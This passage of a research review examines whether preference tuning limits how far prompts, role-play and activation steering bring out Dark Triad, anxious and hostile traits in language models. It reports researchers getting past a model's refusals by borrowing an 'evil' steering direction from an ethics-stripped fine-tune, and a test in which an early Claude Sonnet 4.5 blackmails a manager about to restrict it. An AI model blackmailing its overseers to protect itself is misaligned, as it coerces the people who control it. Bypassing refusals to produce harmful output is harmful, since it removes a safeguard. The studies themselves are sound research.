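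In the legal setting, Popa and colleagues told the model to appear severely impaired. Scores rose substantially, but less than in the job setting. They conclude that models remain sensitive to the setting even under explicit instructions. But the two instructions also differed in content. "Ruthless" and "strategic" nearly define Machiavellianism, whereas a severely impaired person need not be manipulative or grandiose. The job prompt may have had a larger effect just because it matched the test better.

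A similar mismatch could explain some of the variation in psychopathy scores. Psychopathy includes impulsivity, and a careful strategist wouldn't choose impulsive actions. A prompt that asked for recklessness and indifference to others might have produced higher scores. The experiment used only one explicit prompt for each setting, so it can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the wording.

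### Missing answers

After the explicit instructions, between 37.4% and 61.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were missing or filtered out, and the share was especially high in the legal setting. Grok 4.3 omitted 7.5% to 20.9% of its answers in the legal setting, and Qwen 2.5 omitted 12.0% on psychopathy. Most other rates were below 3%, so the general result doesn't depend on these models.

Among the answers it did give, GPT-4.1 showed some of the largest increases. Those answers may not be typical of the whole test, however. If a share $m$ of the answers is missing and a share $s$ of the rest are high-trait, the score on the full set of scenarios must lie between

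$$(1-m)\,s \quad\text{and}\quad (1-m)\,s+m$$

The lower limit counts every missing answer as low-trait, and the upper limit counts them all as high-trait. The table shows both limits for a hypothetical model that chooses the high-trait action in 90% of the scenarios it answers.

| Missing answers | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 87% | 90% |
| 20.9% | 71% | 92% |
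| 37.4% | 56% | 94% |
| 61.1% | 35% | 96% |

The right figure depends on the question. If we want to know how often this prompt gets a high-trait answer, we should count missing answers as failures and use the lower limit. To estimate what the model would choose if it always answered, we would need to know why answers are missing. If the model refuses the most callous scenarios, the remaining scenarios may be too mild to represent the trait. If the provider's filter blocks callous answers the model has already produced, the remaining answers understate how often the model chose the callous action.

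Popa and colleagues suspect that safety mechanisms caused the omissions, but their figures don't separate refusals by the model from filtering by the provider. A researcher who wants to simulate a callous person is missing more than a third of the answers either way, but the difference is essential for someone studying the model's own tendencies. O'Malley's method hides this problem completely, because when a model refused a question about mental illness, the study repeated the request until it had 100 complete runs.

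### Faking good and faking bad

People can move their Dark Triad scores much further when they try to look bad than when they try to look good. Walker and MacCann, in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, divided 834 students into groups that rated themselves or an imagined friend. Some answered honestly, others imagined a test for a job they badly wanted, and the rest imagined one for a job they wanted to avoid. The table gives the average self-ratings on a short questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

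| Trait | Honest | Looking good | Looking bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 2.21 | 1.71 | 4.18 |
| Narcissism | 2.65 | 2.19 | 4.03 |
| Psychopathy | 1.87 | 1.33 | 4.50 |

Psychopathy scores fell by 0.85 standard deviations in the students who wanted to look good and rose by 3.50 in those who wanted to look bad. The rise was larger partly because honest scores are already low, which leaves more room to rise than to fall. But the students who wanted to look bad also used more of the room they had, covering 84% of the distance to the top of the scale, while those who wanted to look good covered 62% of the distance to the bottom.

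The models in Popa and colleagues' first experiment showed the opposite pattern, changing more consistently towards looking good. Preference tuning might explain this, but the students also had much clearer cues, since someone who wants to avoid a job knows that a bad impression helps. When the models received explicit instructions, they too produced very large increases.

No experiment here gives models equally clear instructions to look good and to look bad. Popa and colleagues used explicit instructions only for looking bad, while Okada and colleagues used them only for looking good, and with a different test. It is therefore still an open question whether faking bad is harder for tuned models than faking good.

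Students exaggerated psychopathy more than any other trait, but the models' increases were least consistent on it. Training might have made callous choices harder to elicit than manipulative or boastful ones, which would fit Lee and colleagues' difficulty in producing high psychopathy with simple prompts. For now, the poor match between the instructions and the trait explains this equally well.

Even the direction in which faking moves a score can depend on the questionnaire. In the student study, people who wanted to look good scored higher on a longer Machiavellianism inventory, and people who wanted to look bad scored lower. The inventory includes items on working hard and considering consequences, which employers like. Its total score can therefore combine attractive and unattractive qualities, and an instruction to look bad may raise one part while lowering the other.

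### What a high score on request means

In the explicit results, a short instruction was enough to produce high Machiavellianism and narcissism scores in most of the seven models. This contradicts the strongest claim about preference tuning, since tuning had not put those answers out of reach of prompting. However, the test measures choices between written actions, and a model that picks the manipulative option might still not manipulate anyone in a long conversation. Han and colleagues found that personas changed models' descriptions of themselves much more than their behavior.

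The results don't show that the models had a hidden ruthless disposition, any more than an average of 4.50 for psychopathy shows that the students were secretly psychopaths. Better evidence would be a rise in scores when the models no longer had a reason to make a good impression and were not told to make a bad one.

The baseline prompt in Popa and colleagues' experiment partly tested this by promising privacy. Most psychopathy scores were still near zero, as we would expect if the models really had little tendency to choose callous actions. But training may have made their answers insensitive to a promise of privacy, and the study had no condition without the promise for comparison.

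None of these experiments compares a base model with its tuned version, so they cannot show whether tuning narrowed the range of scores that prompts can produce. Lee and colleagues have already used TRAIT on one model after each stage of its training. Repeating their test with honest, flattering and unflattering prompts would show whether tuning lowered only the default score or also the highest score a prompt can produce. The base model's prompt would have to establish the character in a passage for the model to continue.

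## What prompts and role-play can bring out

A short instruction can make many tuned models pick ruthless actions on a multiple-choice test. Writing a convincing villain or depressed patient is harder, and models often do it badly, usually because their portrayals lack subtlety, variety or persistence. But the portrayals contain plenty of aggression and distress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning has made these traits impossible to elicit.

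### How much of a scale prompts can cover

The reachable range under prompting runs from the lowest to the highest score that a stated set of prompts can produce. If persona prompts for a high level of a trait give an average score of $S_{\text{high}}$, and prompts for a low level give $S_{\text{low}}$, together they span this share of the scale:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{high}} - S_{\text{low}}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

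In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' ADHD experiment, the average scores were 29.0 and 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 36, so the gap between them covered 77% of the scale ($R$ = 77%). Better prompts might have covered more, so $R$ is a minimum estimate of what prompting can do. $R$ can be small either because the high average, $S_{\text{high}}$, is too low or because the low average is too high, and for a disfavoured trait $S_{\text{high}}$ matters more.

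### Psychopathy and neuroticism on TRAIT

The belief that tuned models resist certain traits comes in large part from work by Lee and colleagues. They told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller tuned models to be high or low in each of eight traits, using three different wordings and adding an explanation of the trait. High-trait prompts produced an average score of 85.6 out of 100, but only 79.8 for psychopathy and 72.3 for neuroticism. The last column of the table averages the results from each model's most effective wording.

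| Trait | High-trait prompts | Low-trait prompts | Share of scale spanned | High-trait prompts, best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 79.8 | 8.9 | 71% | 96.9 |
| Neuroticism | 72.3 | 14.9 | 57% | 85.9 |
| Machiavellianism | 87.3 | 12.2 | 75% | 92.1 |
| Narcissism | 85.4 | 7.6 | 78% | 91.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 93.3 | 29.6 | 64% | 97.6 |

The shortfall in psychopathy came mostly from ineffective wordings. GPT-4 scored 37.3 with one wording, 80.0 with another and 99.7 with the third. With the best wording for each model, psychopathy averaged higher than Machiavellianism or narcissism. Prompting could therefore elicit psychopathy even in these models, although someone who tried only the least effective wording on GPT-4 would have concluded otherwise.

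Neuroticism is a better candidate for a trait that is hard to elicit by prompting, since its scores remained the lowest even with the best wordings. The small Mistral model never scored above 71.1 on it, but GPT-4 reached 94.3, so not all tuned models had this difficulty. Conscientiousness scores had a narrow range because the models struggled to be careless, which is another disfavoured trait.

Lee and colleagues conjecture that alignment training stops prompts from bringing out psychopathy because psychopathy is the trait most closely linked to harm. They could not test this because they gave persona prompts only to tuned models. Without such prompts, their four base models averaged 27.0 on the Dark Triad and their five tuned models averaged 9.3, but most of the base and tuned models were not versions of the same model.

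The base version of Llama 2 scored 48.1 on psychopathy, about what guessing would give, and the tuned chat version scored 21.4. When told to be highly psychopathic, the chat version averaged 72.2 and reached 97.2 with the most effective wording. Post-training had lowered the model's default score, but a prompt could still raise it to about twice the base model's.

Wording also affects the comparison between stages of training. The 16.5-point fall in neuroticism after instruction tuning came from one wording of the test prompt. With the other two, neuroticism fell by 0.6 and 24.0 points. Psychopathy fell by at least 24 points with all three wordings, so that result is much more reliable.

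These results are now mainly of historical interest, since all four prompted models are several generations old. In the closest newer study, Popa and colleagues explicitly instructed models to look bad, which sharply raised most scores on the same test, though psychopathy scores again varied most.

### Four causes of a weak portrayal

TRAIT makes a trait relatively easy to express. Lee and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the four options, so the model could not refuse and did not have to write anything. When a model has to write freely, a weak portrayal can have four causes, which the table illustrates with a model asked to play a bitter landlord.

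| Cause | What happens | Design that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or drops the role to add a warning | Count refusals separately, or compare the probabilities of fixed answers |
| Lack of skill | The landlord's threats make no sense given what he wants | Have the model play an equally complicated but likeable character |
| Softened style | The landlord evicts the tenant but keeps apologising | Rate the character's actions and tone separately, and vary the instructions on tone |
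| Narrower range | No prompt makes the landlord more than mildly bitter | Give the base and tuned versions the same characters and many prompts, then compare the most bitter results |

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how researchers ask. When Lee and colleagues let eight models answer in their own words, the models refused 45.7% of the items in a standard Dark Triad questionnaire but only 3.3% of TRAIT's Dark Triad scenarios. The questionnaire items are about the model itself, whereas the scenarios are about what someone should do.

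Skill is harder to isolate. A con man and a spy working for a good cause both have to lie convincingly. If a model plays the spy well and the con man badly, it can evidently write deception, so something other than a lack of skill must be weakening its portrayal of the con man.

A narrower range is the hardest cause to establish, because the other three also lower the highest score and researchers have to rule them out first.

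### Playing villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading chat models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and a scene.

Another language model then listed every inconsistency with the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score for fidelity to the character was

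$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severity ratings, $D_m$ is the highest single rating and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks.

| Moral level | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Almost three-quarters of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists. Going from egoists to malicious characters made little further difference. The whole gap between paragons and villains is modest, equal to about one extra point of severity per character. A character who spoke four fewer times would lose the same amount, so part of the gap could come from villains having shorter parts.

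The score measures how faithfully a model plays a character, not how much hostility it can express. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of "calculated smiles and subtle provocations" and lost 8 points for inconsistencies. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, the queen shouted insults and the king threatened to send her back in pieces. It lost 16 points, 7 for open rage and aggression and 9 because the characters gave away sensitive information. The weaker portrayal was more openly hostile, which Yi and colleagues describe as a common failure. We would expect the opposite if tuning had made hostility unreachable.

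Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which might discourage deceptive language more than aggression. They point out that hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) villains had some of the highest average penalties. But loyal villains had a penalty of 3.74, and even loyal paragons had a higher penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33), though developers have no obvious reason to train models against loyalty. These averages are hard to interpret because every character has several traits, and the penalty for one may come from another.

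The ranking of models is also weak evidence for this explanation. Yi and colleagues note that the Claude models, which are known for strong safety training, play villains worse than their general ability would suggest. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.56 on villains, higher than Grok 4 at 2.54 and Qwen3-Max at 2.33. The study also did not independently measure how much safety training each model had received.

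Lack of skill could explain much of the result, because a schemer has to hide a plan from the other characters while the dialogue advances it. But letting models reason before writing, which should help with planning, left the average score for villains almost unchanged, at 2.57 compared with 2.59, which counts against this explanation. Testing equally devious heroes would help settle whether skill is the cause, and a comparison with base models would show whether tuning plays any part.

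### Simulated patients

Developers use language models as practice patients for therapists, which requires the models to portray depression, anxiety and distrust. *The Average Patient* (2026) uses questionnaires to test how well 17 models do this. Each model played patients described only by a single line stating how severe their illness was. For depression, the models completed the PHQ-9, which rates nine symptoms from 0 to 3.

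| Stated severity of depression | Usual range of totals | Median total from the models |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

The models exaggerated depression at every level of severity except the highest, so tuning had not prevented them from reporting severe depression. But their simulated patients with the same total score varied less than real people did. Suppose one patient scores 1 on all nine symptoms, and another scores 3 on three symptoms and 0 on the other six. Both have a total of 9, but their answers differ by 12 points when we add up the differences on each symptom. By this measure, for totals from 15 to 24, two real people with the same total differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two simulated patients from the same model. In this range, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions,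 and the models to at most 4.5%.

The proposed explanation is that a model gives every symptom the level typical of the stated illness. The prompt also names only one of four severities, which can distinguish only four patients, so any other differences have to come from randomness in the model's answers. When the researchers had a model put a real person's symptom profile into words, half to two-thirds of the missing variation returned in interviews. Much of the narrowness therefore came from vague prompts and isn't evidence that tuning removed anything.

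People did better on a similarly simple task. In an earlier study, uninjured students completed a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms, pretending they had been injured in order to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. For models playing an injured student, this ratio never exceeded 0.37. Fakers evidently know that real patients don't have every symptom, and the models either lacked this knowledge or didn't use it.

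Simulated patients also recover too quickly in conversation. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) had seven models play patients, using profiles drawn from human conversations about depression, and talk to an AI counsellor for up to 16 turns. Another language model classified each message by its stage in therapy. Throughout the 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients' messages remained in the "problem" stage, with repetitive stories and little reflection. Simulated patients began to leave that stage by about the third turn, and positive messages were increasing by the fourth.

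This looks like softened style, since the patients start out negative and then become too cooperative. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), mental health experts also found a simulated distressed client too agreeable and too polished. But the comparison in *PSI-Bench* is imperfect, because the human conversations were crowd-sourced or acted, and the people in them were not talking to the same AI counsellor. A very supportive counsellor could speed up anyone's recovery, although the results held with a second AI counsellor.

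The instructions given to a simulated patient also affect its realism. Hoang and colleagues tried two frameworks for building patients, one based on a model of the patient's thoughts and beliefs and the other on behavioural rules written by experts. The choice of framework affected realism more than the size of the language model did. If better instructions make a patient more realistic, at least part of the problem lies in the prompt. *ResidencyRL* (2026) goes further, with a simulated patient that checks each draft reply for faults such as being too cooperative. At the highest difficulty, the patient is designed to keep up a deception over several turns.

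Distrust is closer to hostility than depression is, and prompting a model to be distrustful can change how a conversation turns out. In *DischargeBench* (2026), AI educators explained medical information to simulated patients who were leaving hospital. All eight educators scored lowest on one main measure when the patient was distrustful and second lowest when the patient was anxious. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones. Scores with distrustful patients were low mostly because the patient could not restate its diagnosis. The persona therefore affected more than the patient's self-description, unlike the agreeable and self-controlled personas in Han and colleagues' experiments.

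### Anxiety after distressing stories

A prompt can raise a model's anxiety score without asking for anxiety. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80, about how anxious it felt at that moment. Before each question, the model read a roughly 300-word first-person account of a traumatic event.

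| What the model read first | Average anxiety score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.8 |
| A traumatic story (average of five) | 67.8 |
| The military story | 77.2 |
| A traumatic story, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

In people, scores up to 37 count as no or low anxiety, and scores from 45 count as high. The military story put the model's score 95% of the way up the scale. A habit of agreeing with everything can't explain this, because half of the 20 statements describe feeling calm or well, so full agreement with all of them would give a score of only 50. Prompt length can't explain it either, since neutral texts led to lower scores than any of the traumatic stories did.

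It is less clear whose anxiety the model was reporting. After a first-person account of combat, "I am tense" could refer to the soldier, in which case the model was continuing a character rather than describing itself as an assistant. Researchers could check this by presenting the same events in the third person, or as a message from a user who needs help. Either way, the results show that this tuned model could score close to the maximum for anxiety without being told to be anxious. The experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and measured only self-reports, unlike Soligo and colleagues' study of Gemma.

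### Recognising a trait in someone else

A model presumably needs to recognise a trait to portray it well. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small tuned version of Gemma could infer users' Big Five traits from their stated preferences, such as enjoying concerts only from the standing area near the stage. It was right 54.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 85.69% when it judged possible choices, such as booking a reserved seat, instead of users' preferences.

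The errors were concentrated among users with low levels of a trait. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to preference tuning, which they believe taught the model to treat low scores as bad behaviour and to avoid assigning them to users. If they are right, tuning damaged the model's ability to recognise disfavoured traits as well as its ability to express them.

But a general habit of answering "high" would explain the errors more simply than an avoidance of unflattering labels. The model recognised low agreeableness 5% of the time and low neuroticism 40% of the time. The overall average is exactly 54.5% if it never recognised low openness, conscientiousness or extraversion and always recognised a high level of every trait, including neuroticism. A model that avoided unflattering labels should have missed high neuroticism more often than low neuroticism. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low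 neuroticism may have raised safety concerns, since their dataset equates it with a preference for risk, but this wouldn't explain why the model called users highly neurotic so readily.

The study also had no base model for comparison, and other tuned models did much better on a related task. The models were given only trait labels for the user's preferences and for four possible answers, and had to pick the answer that matched. Gemma was right 37.75% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini were right more than 97% of the time, and at least 85% of the time for each low trait. Since developers had tuned these two models too, Gemma's errors probably had more to do with its limited ability than with preference tuning.

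## Evidence from inside the network

When a prompt fails to bring out a trait, researchers can instead change the model's activations while it writes. In tuned models, this has raised most of the disfavoured traits tested, sometimes almost to the top of the scale, though self-interest barely moved in one experiment and several traits were hard to raise in another. These results don't show whether tuning shrank the internal representation of the traits. That requires a comparison with the base model, which few researchers have made.

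### Finding a trait direction

The activations at one layer of a network are a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the activations for hostile replies tend to lie in one part of this space and those for friendly replies in another, the line from the friendly average to the hostile average is a trait direction.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use a standard method for finding one. They write 40 questions that might bring out the trait. The model answers them under a system prompt that tells it to show the trait, and again under one that tells it not to. The researchers average the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ over each reply and subtract one group's mean from the other's:

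$$v_\ell = \text{mean of } h_\ell \text{ (trait shown)} - \text{mean of } h_\ell \text{ (trait not shown)}$$

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this direction at the same layer while it answers new questions:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

A strength $\alpha$ of 1 moves the activations by the full distance between the two averages, and a negative $\alpha$ moves them the other way. The prompt no longer mentions the trait, so any change in the replies comes from the added numbers. But the method first needs a prompt that gets the model to show the trait, because if the model refuses, there are no replies to average.

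### Three ways a representation can shrink

A "smaller internal representation" could mean that the averages for hostile and friendly text are closer together, that hostility is harder to detect from the activations, or that a push of a given size along the direction changes behaviour less. One of these can be true without the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose the activations for each kind of text follow a bell curve around their average, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the averages are a distance $g$ apart, a cut-off halfway between them classifies a share $\Phi(g/2\sigma)$ of the texts correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

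| Model | Gap $g$ | Scatter $\sigma$ | Texts classified correctly | Rise in hostility per unit added | Rise from adding the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 5 | 84% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Smaller gap | 4 | 1 | 98% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| More scatter | 10 | 10 | 69% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Weaker effect | 10 | 5 | 84% | 0.02 | 0.2 |

In the model with the smaller gap, the distance between hostile and friendly text has shrunk by 60%. Hostility is still easier to read from its activations than from the base model's, and its later layers compensate for the weaker signal. In the bottom row's model, hostility is as easy to read as before but has almost no influence on the output, so only that model would be hard to steer.

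The unit of steering also affects the comparison. At a strength of 1, the tuned model, which has the smaller gap, gets a push of 4 units and the base model gets 10, and hostility rises by 2.0 points in both. If researchers add 4 units to each, hostility rises by 2.0 points in the tuned model but only 0.8 in the base model, so the tuned model looks more sensitive. Tuning could also rotate the direction, in which case a direction taken from the base model would pick up less of the difference in the tuned model, even if the full difference were still there.

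### Reading neuroticism and producing it

Real experiments have found the same separation between reading a trait and producing it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* had a tuned Llama model answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. It then gave the model these self-descriptions, asked it everyday questions, and used linear regression to find the directions in its activations that best predicted the characters' scores. For emotional stability and the other four traits, these directions cleanly separated adjectives typical of high and low scorers, especially in the middle and late layers. The tuned model therefore still clearly represented differences in neuroticism.

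Steering with these directions was much less successful. It changed which statements about extraversion the model chose, but it had no effect once the prompt described an extroverted character, and open-ended replies hardly changed. The technique may partly explain this, because the researchers steered only at the last token of the prompt, and the replies turned to gibberish at strengths above 0.4. Another possible reason is that regression finds whichever combination of activations best predicts a score, which later layers may not use.

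Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, had more success with neuroticism. They applied a sparse autoencoder to a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers compared 500 pairs of reactions, each containing one reaction typical of a neurotic person and one typical of a calm person in the same situation. One feature was active in 322 of the neurotic reactions and 48 of the calm ones. After the researchers reworded the reactions, the counts were 252 and 101, so the feature partly reflected the wording but mostly the meaning.

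They then steered the model with this feature while it took the TRAIT test, and had it explain its reasoning before choosing an action. For comparison, they also tried a persona prompt and an ordinary mean-difference direction. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

| Push towards neuroticism | Neurotic choices among valid answers | Valid answers | Neurotic choices among all answers |
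|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 96% | 20% |
| Persona prompt | 22% | 97% | 21% |
| Single feature | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| Mean-difference direction | 93% | 14% | 13% |

Steering with the mean-difference direction produced fewer neurotic choices in total than no steering. It seems to work best only if we leave out the answers that were incoherent or ignored the instructions. Steering studies that report trait scores without checking whether the replies still make sense can therefore overstate how far steering can shift a trait. The researchers tested only one strength in each direction, so a weaker push might have kept more answers usable.

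On the personality test, the persona prompt had almost no effect, while the single feature doubled the rate of neurotic choices. On a separate test of social skills, using the feature to push the model towards neuroticism weakened goal regulation and rule following but improved creative skill. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with research on people.

The best layer for reading something can also differ from the best layer for changing it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction that predicts which of two tasks a model will choose. In Gemma 3, the prediction generalised best at layer 32, but steering with it worked best at layer 23, where it moved the chance of choosing a task from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

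The effect of steering along this direction depended on the persona the model was playing. Steering made an evil persona more evil, but it changed the default assistant's behaviour without measurably changing how evil its replies were. A comparison of the effect per unit of steering before and after tuning would therefore have to use the same persona in both versions.

### Fifty-three traits in two tuned models

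Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest steering study. They tested 53 traits in two tuned models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with strengths up to 2.5 at several layers. A language model scored how strongly each reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers then sorted the traits into three groups:

- Natural: the score is at least 70 without steering, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
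- Steerable: the score starts below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- Intractable: the score starts below 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, or the method can't produce a usable direction.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B (steerable / natural / intractable) | gpt-oss-20b (steerable / natural / intractable) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 for clinicians | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| 19 generic | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, and no direction for "evil" |
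| 8 for primary teachers | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| 9 for AI agents | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

A psychologist who had not seen the results judged ten of the clinician traits undesirable. Zeng and colleagues write that all ten were steerable. But they count only ten steerable clinician traits per model, including an exploratory style that the psychologist considered desirable in moderation, which suggests that nine of the undesirable traits were steerable in each model. By either count, most of the undesirable traits were weak by default and easy to strengthen.

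However, these ten traits include reassuring patients too quickly, agreeing with them too much and becoming over-intimate, which exaggerate an assistant's usual friendliness. Most of the ten are unlike hostility or callousness. A cold clinician would have been a better test. The researchers could have tried to produce one by subtracting the empathy direction, but they did not systematically test negative strengths.

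The generic traits are more informative. In Qwen, steering raised impoliteness by an average of 40.8 points across layers, one of the largest gains for any trait. Anger and neuroticism also had some of the largest gains at their best layers. None of Qwen's generic traits, including somberness, were intractable to steering. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning makes hostility and anxiety impossible to elicit.

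The four generic traits that proved intractable in gpt-oss-20b could support that idea, but Zeng and colleagues do not name them in their discussion. They describe these traits as "harm-adjacent" and say that the model resists personality directions that work easily in Qwen. The four could include anger or neuroticism.

A trait can also be classified as intractable even though steering can elicit it, because the gain is averaged over all the layers tested, usually five to seven, and steering often works at only some of them. A trait that rose by 45 points at one layer and not at all at four others would have an average gain of 9 points and count as intractable, because the cut-off is 10. Moving the cut-off to 5 or 15 changes the classification of up to ten traits per model, though the broad differences between the groups remain.

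Zeng and colleagues did not run controls that would show whether a gain is specific to the trait, such as steering with random directions of the same length or with directions calculated after shuffling the labels on the replies. Any strong steering might make a model's writing more erratic, which could raise its scores for exaggeration or false claims. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points, so steering can do unintended damage. Random steering seems less likely to make a model angry, but only a control could rule that out. The judge was also gpt-oss-20b, so this model scored its own replies.

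Traits that respond to steering separately may not combine. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen with every pair of generic traits at full strength. In 40 of the 171 pairs, including anger with evil, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. Two full-strength pushes may disturb the network too much. Weaker pushes might work better, as might a direction taken from replies that show both traits.

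### Recovering an "evil" direction

The standard method failed for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write examples when that word appeared in the system prompt. Zeng and colleagues instead used a public version that someone had fine-tuned to be less constrained by ethics. This version followed the instructions, averaging evil scores of 56 when told to be evil and 4 when told not to be. They took the direction for "evil" from its replies and added it to the original model's activations.

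The original model's evil score rose to an average of 61.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 48.6, so most replies must have scored near 0 or near 100. The push seems to have made the model switch between harmful and acceptable replies rather than write moderately evil ones throughout. In some of the acceptable replies, the model's written reasoning headed towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy.

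The original model's later layers could evidently still turn this signal into harmful text, although no prompt that the researchers used had produced it. But the direction may carry a general willingness to comply rather than anything specific to evil, and the researchers again did not compare it with a random direction. The refusals also depended on the word "evil", so a prompt describing a cruel character without that word might have produced enough examples in the original model.

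The researchers also searched harder for this trait than for the others. They tried 13 layers, and the highest score came at layer 14. A similar search might have shown that some of the four intractable traits were steerable too.

### Self-interest as a possible exception

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the same method to find directions for both ends of each Big Five trait. The table shows how strongly the replies expressed four of them, on a scale from 0 to 100.

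| Trait | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

At strength 1, carelessness rose by 81.0 points, nervousness by 32.6 and self-interest by only 4.9. Nervousness caught up at strength 2, so a study that stopped at strength 1 would have badly underestimated how far it could rise. Self-interest, the closest of these traits to callousness, remained low at both strengths.

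Feng and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training. That is plausible, but a short steering vector would have the same effect. If the model showed only mild self-interest when told to be selfish, its average activations with and without the trait would be close together, and adding even twice the difference between them would be a small push. Steering each trait with a vector of the same length would show whether selfishness is harder to steer or was only pushed less. Solitary behaviour also responded less than carelessness or nervousness, though developers have little reason to train models against it, so safety training isn't the only reason a trait can be hard to steer.

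Another approach is to subtract a favoured trait. Subtracting the compassion direction at strength 1 lowered compassion from 90.8 to 71.8. The model was still fairly compassionate, but this was a larger change than adding self-interest produced at either strength.

### Emotions before and after post-training

These steering results all come only from tuned models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make one of the few comparisons with a base model in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the activations over that emotion's stories, subtracting the average over all emotions, and removing patterns that also appear in neutral conversations.

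These directions influence what the tuned model does. In one test, an AI assistant learns that a manager who is about to restrict it is having an affair. Adding the "desperate" direction to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it blackmail the manager more often, and adding the "calm" direction made it do so much less often. Subtracting enough of the "calm" direction often made the model email the whole company about the affair instead of blackmailing the manager.

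To see what post-training had changed, the researchers gave the base and post-trained models the same neutral and emotionally challenging prompts. They measured how closely each model's activations just before its reply aligned with each emotion direction. The table shows the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Emotion | Base model | After post-training |
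|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 |
| Anxious | −0.012 | 0.003 |
| Tense | −0.017 | −0.005 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 |
| Hostile | −0.007 | −0.015 |
| Indifferent | 0.005 | −0.011 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 |

Post-training reduced hostility and spite, left anger almost unchanged and increased anxiety. Disfavoured traits evidently don't all change in the same way, which is consistent with the theory of preference tuning if the reward treats them differently. The rise in anxiety doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant became more neurotic, because some of the prompts came from users who were isolating themselves or asking about the model being shut down, and a worried reply may be appropriate there.

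The range of average values was about one and a half times as wide after post-training, so these figures don't suggest a general compression of emotion. In the base model, the averages run from −0.028 for "annoyed" to 0.035 for "empathetic". After post-training, they run from −0.044 for "impatient" to 0.050 for "empathetic". The overall pattern stayed similar, with correlations between the two models of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones.

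But this is the spread between the averages of different emotions. The compression claim is about the distance between more and less of one trait, which an average over prompts can't show. Sofroniew and colleagues also used the tuned model's directions for both models and did not measure whether the directions had changed. Steering the base model with these directions changed its preferences in the expected way, which gives some support to their assumption that the directions kept their meaning. The comparison covers all of Claude's post-training, so it doesn't isolate preference tuning.

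In the same study, the researchers looked for signs of emotions that a character feels but doesn't express. They trained a classifier on dialogues that included characters hiding their emotions. It identified the hidden emotion from 15 possibilities 76% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. This approach therefore can't yet show whether training removed a disposition or taught the model to hide it.

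### The assistant as one character among many

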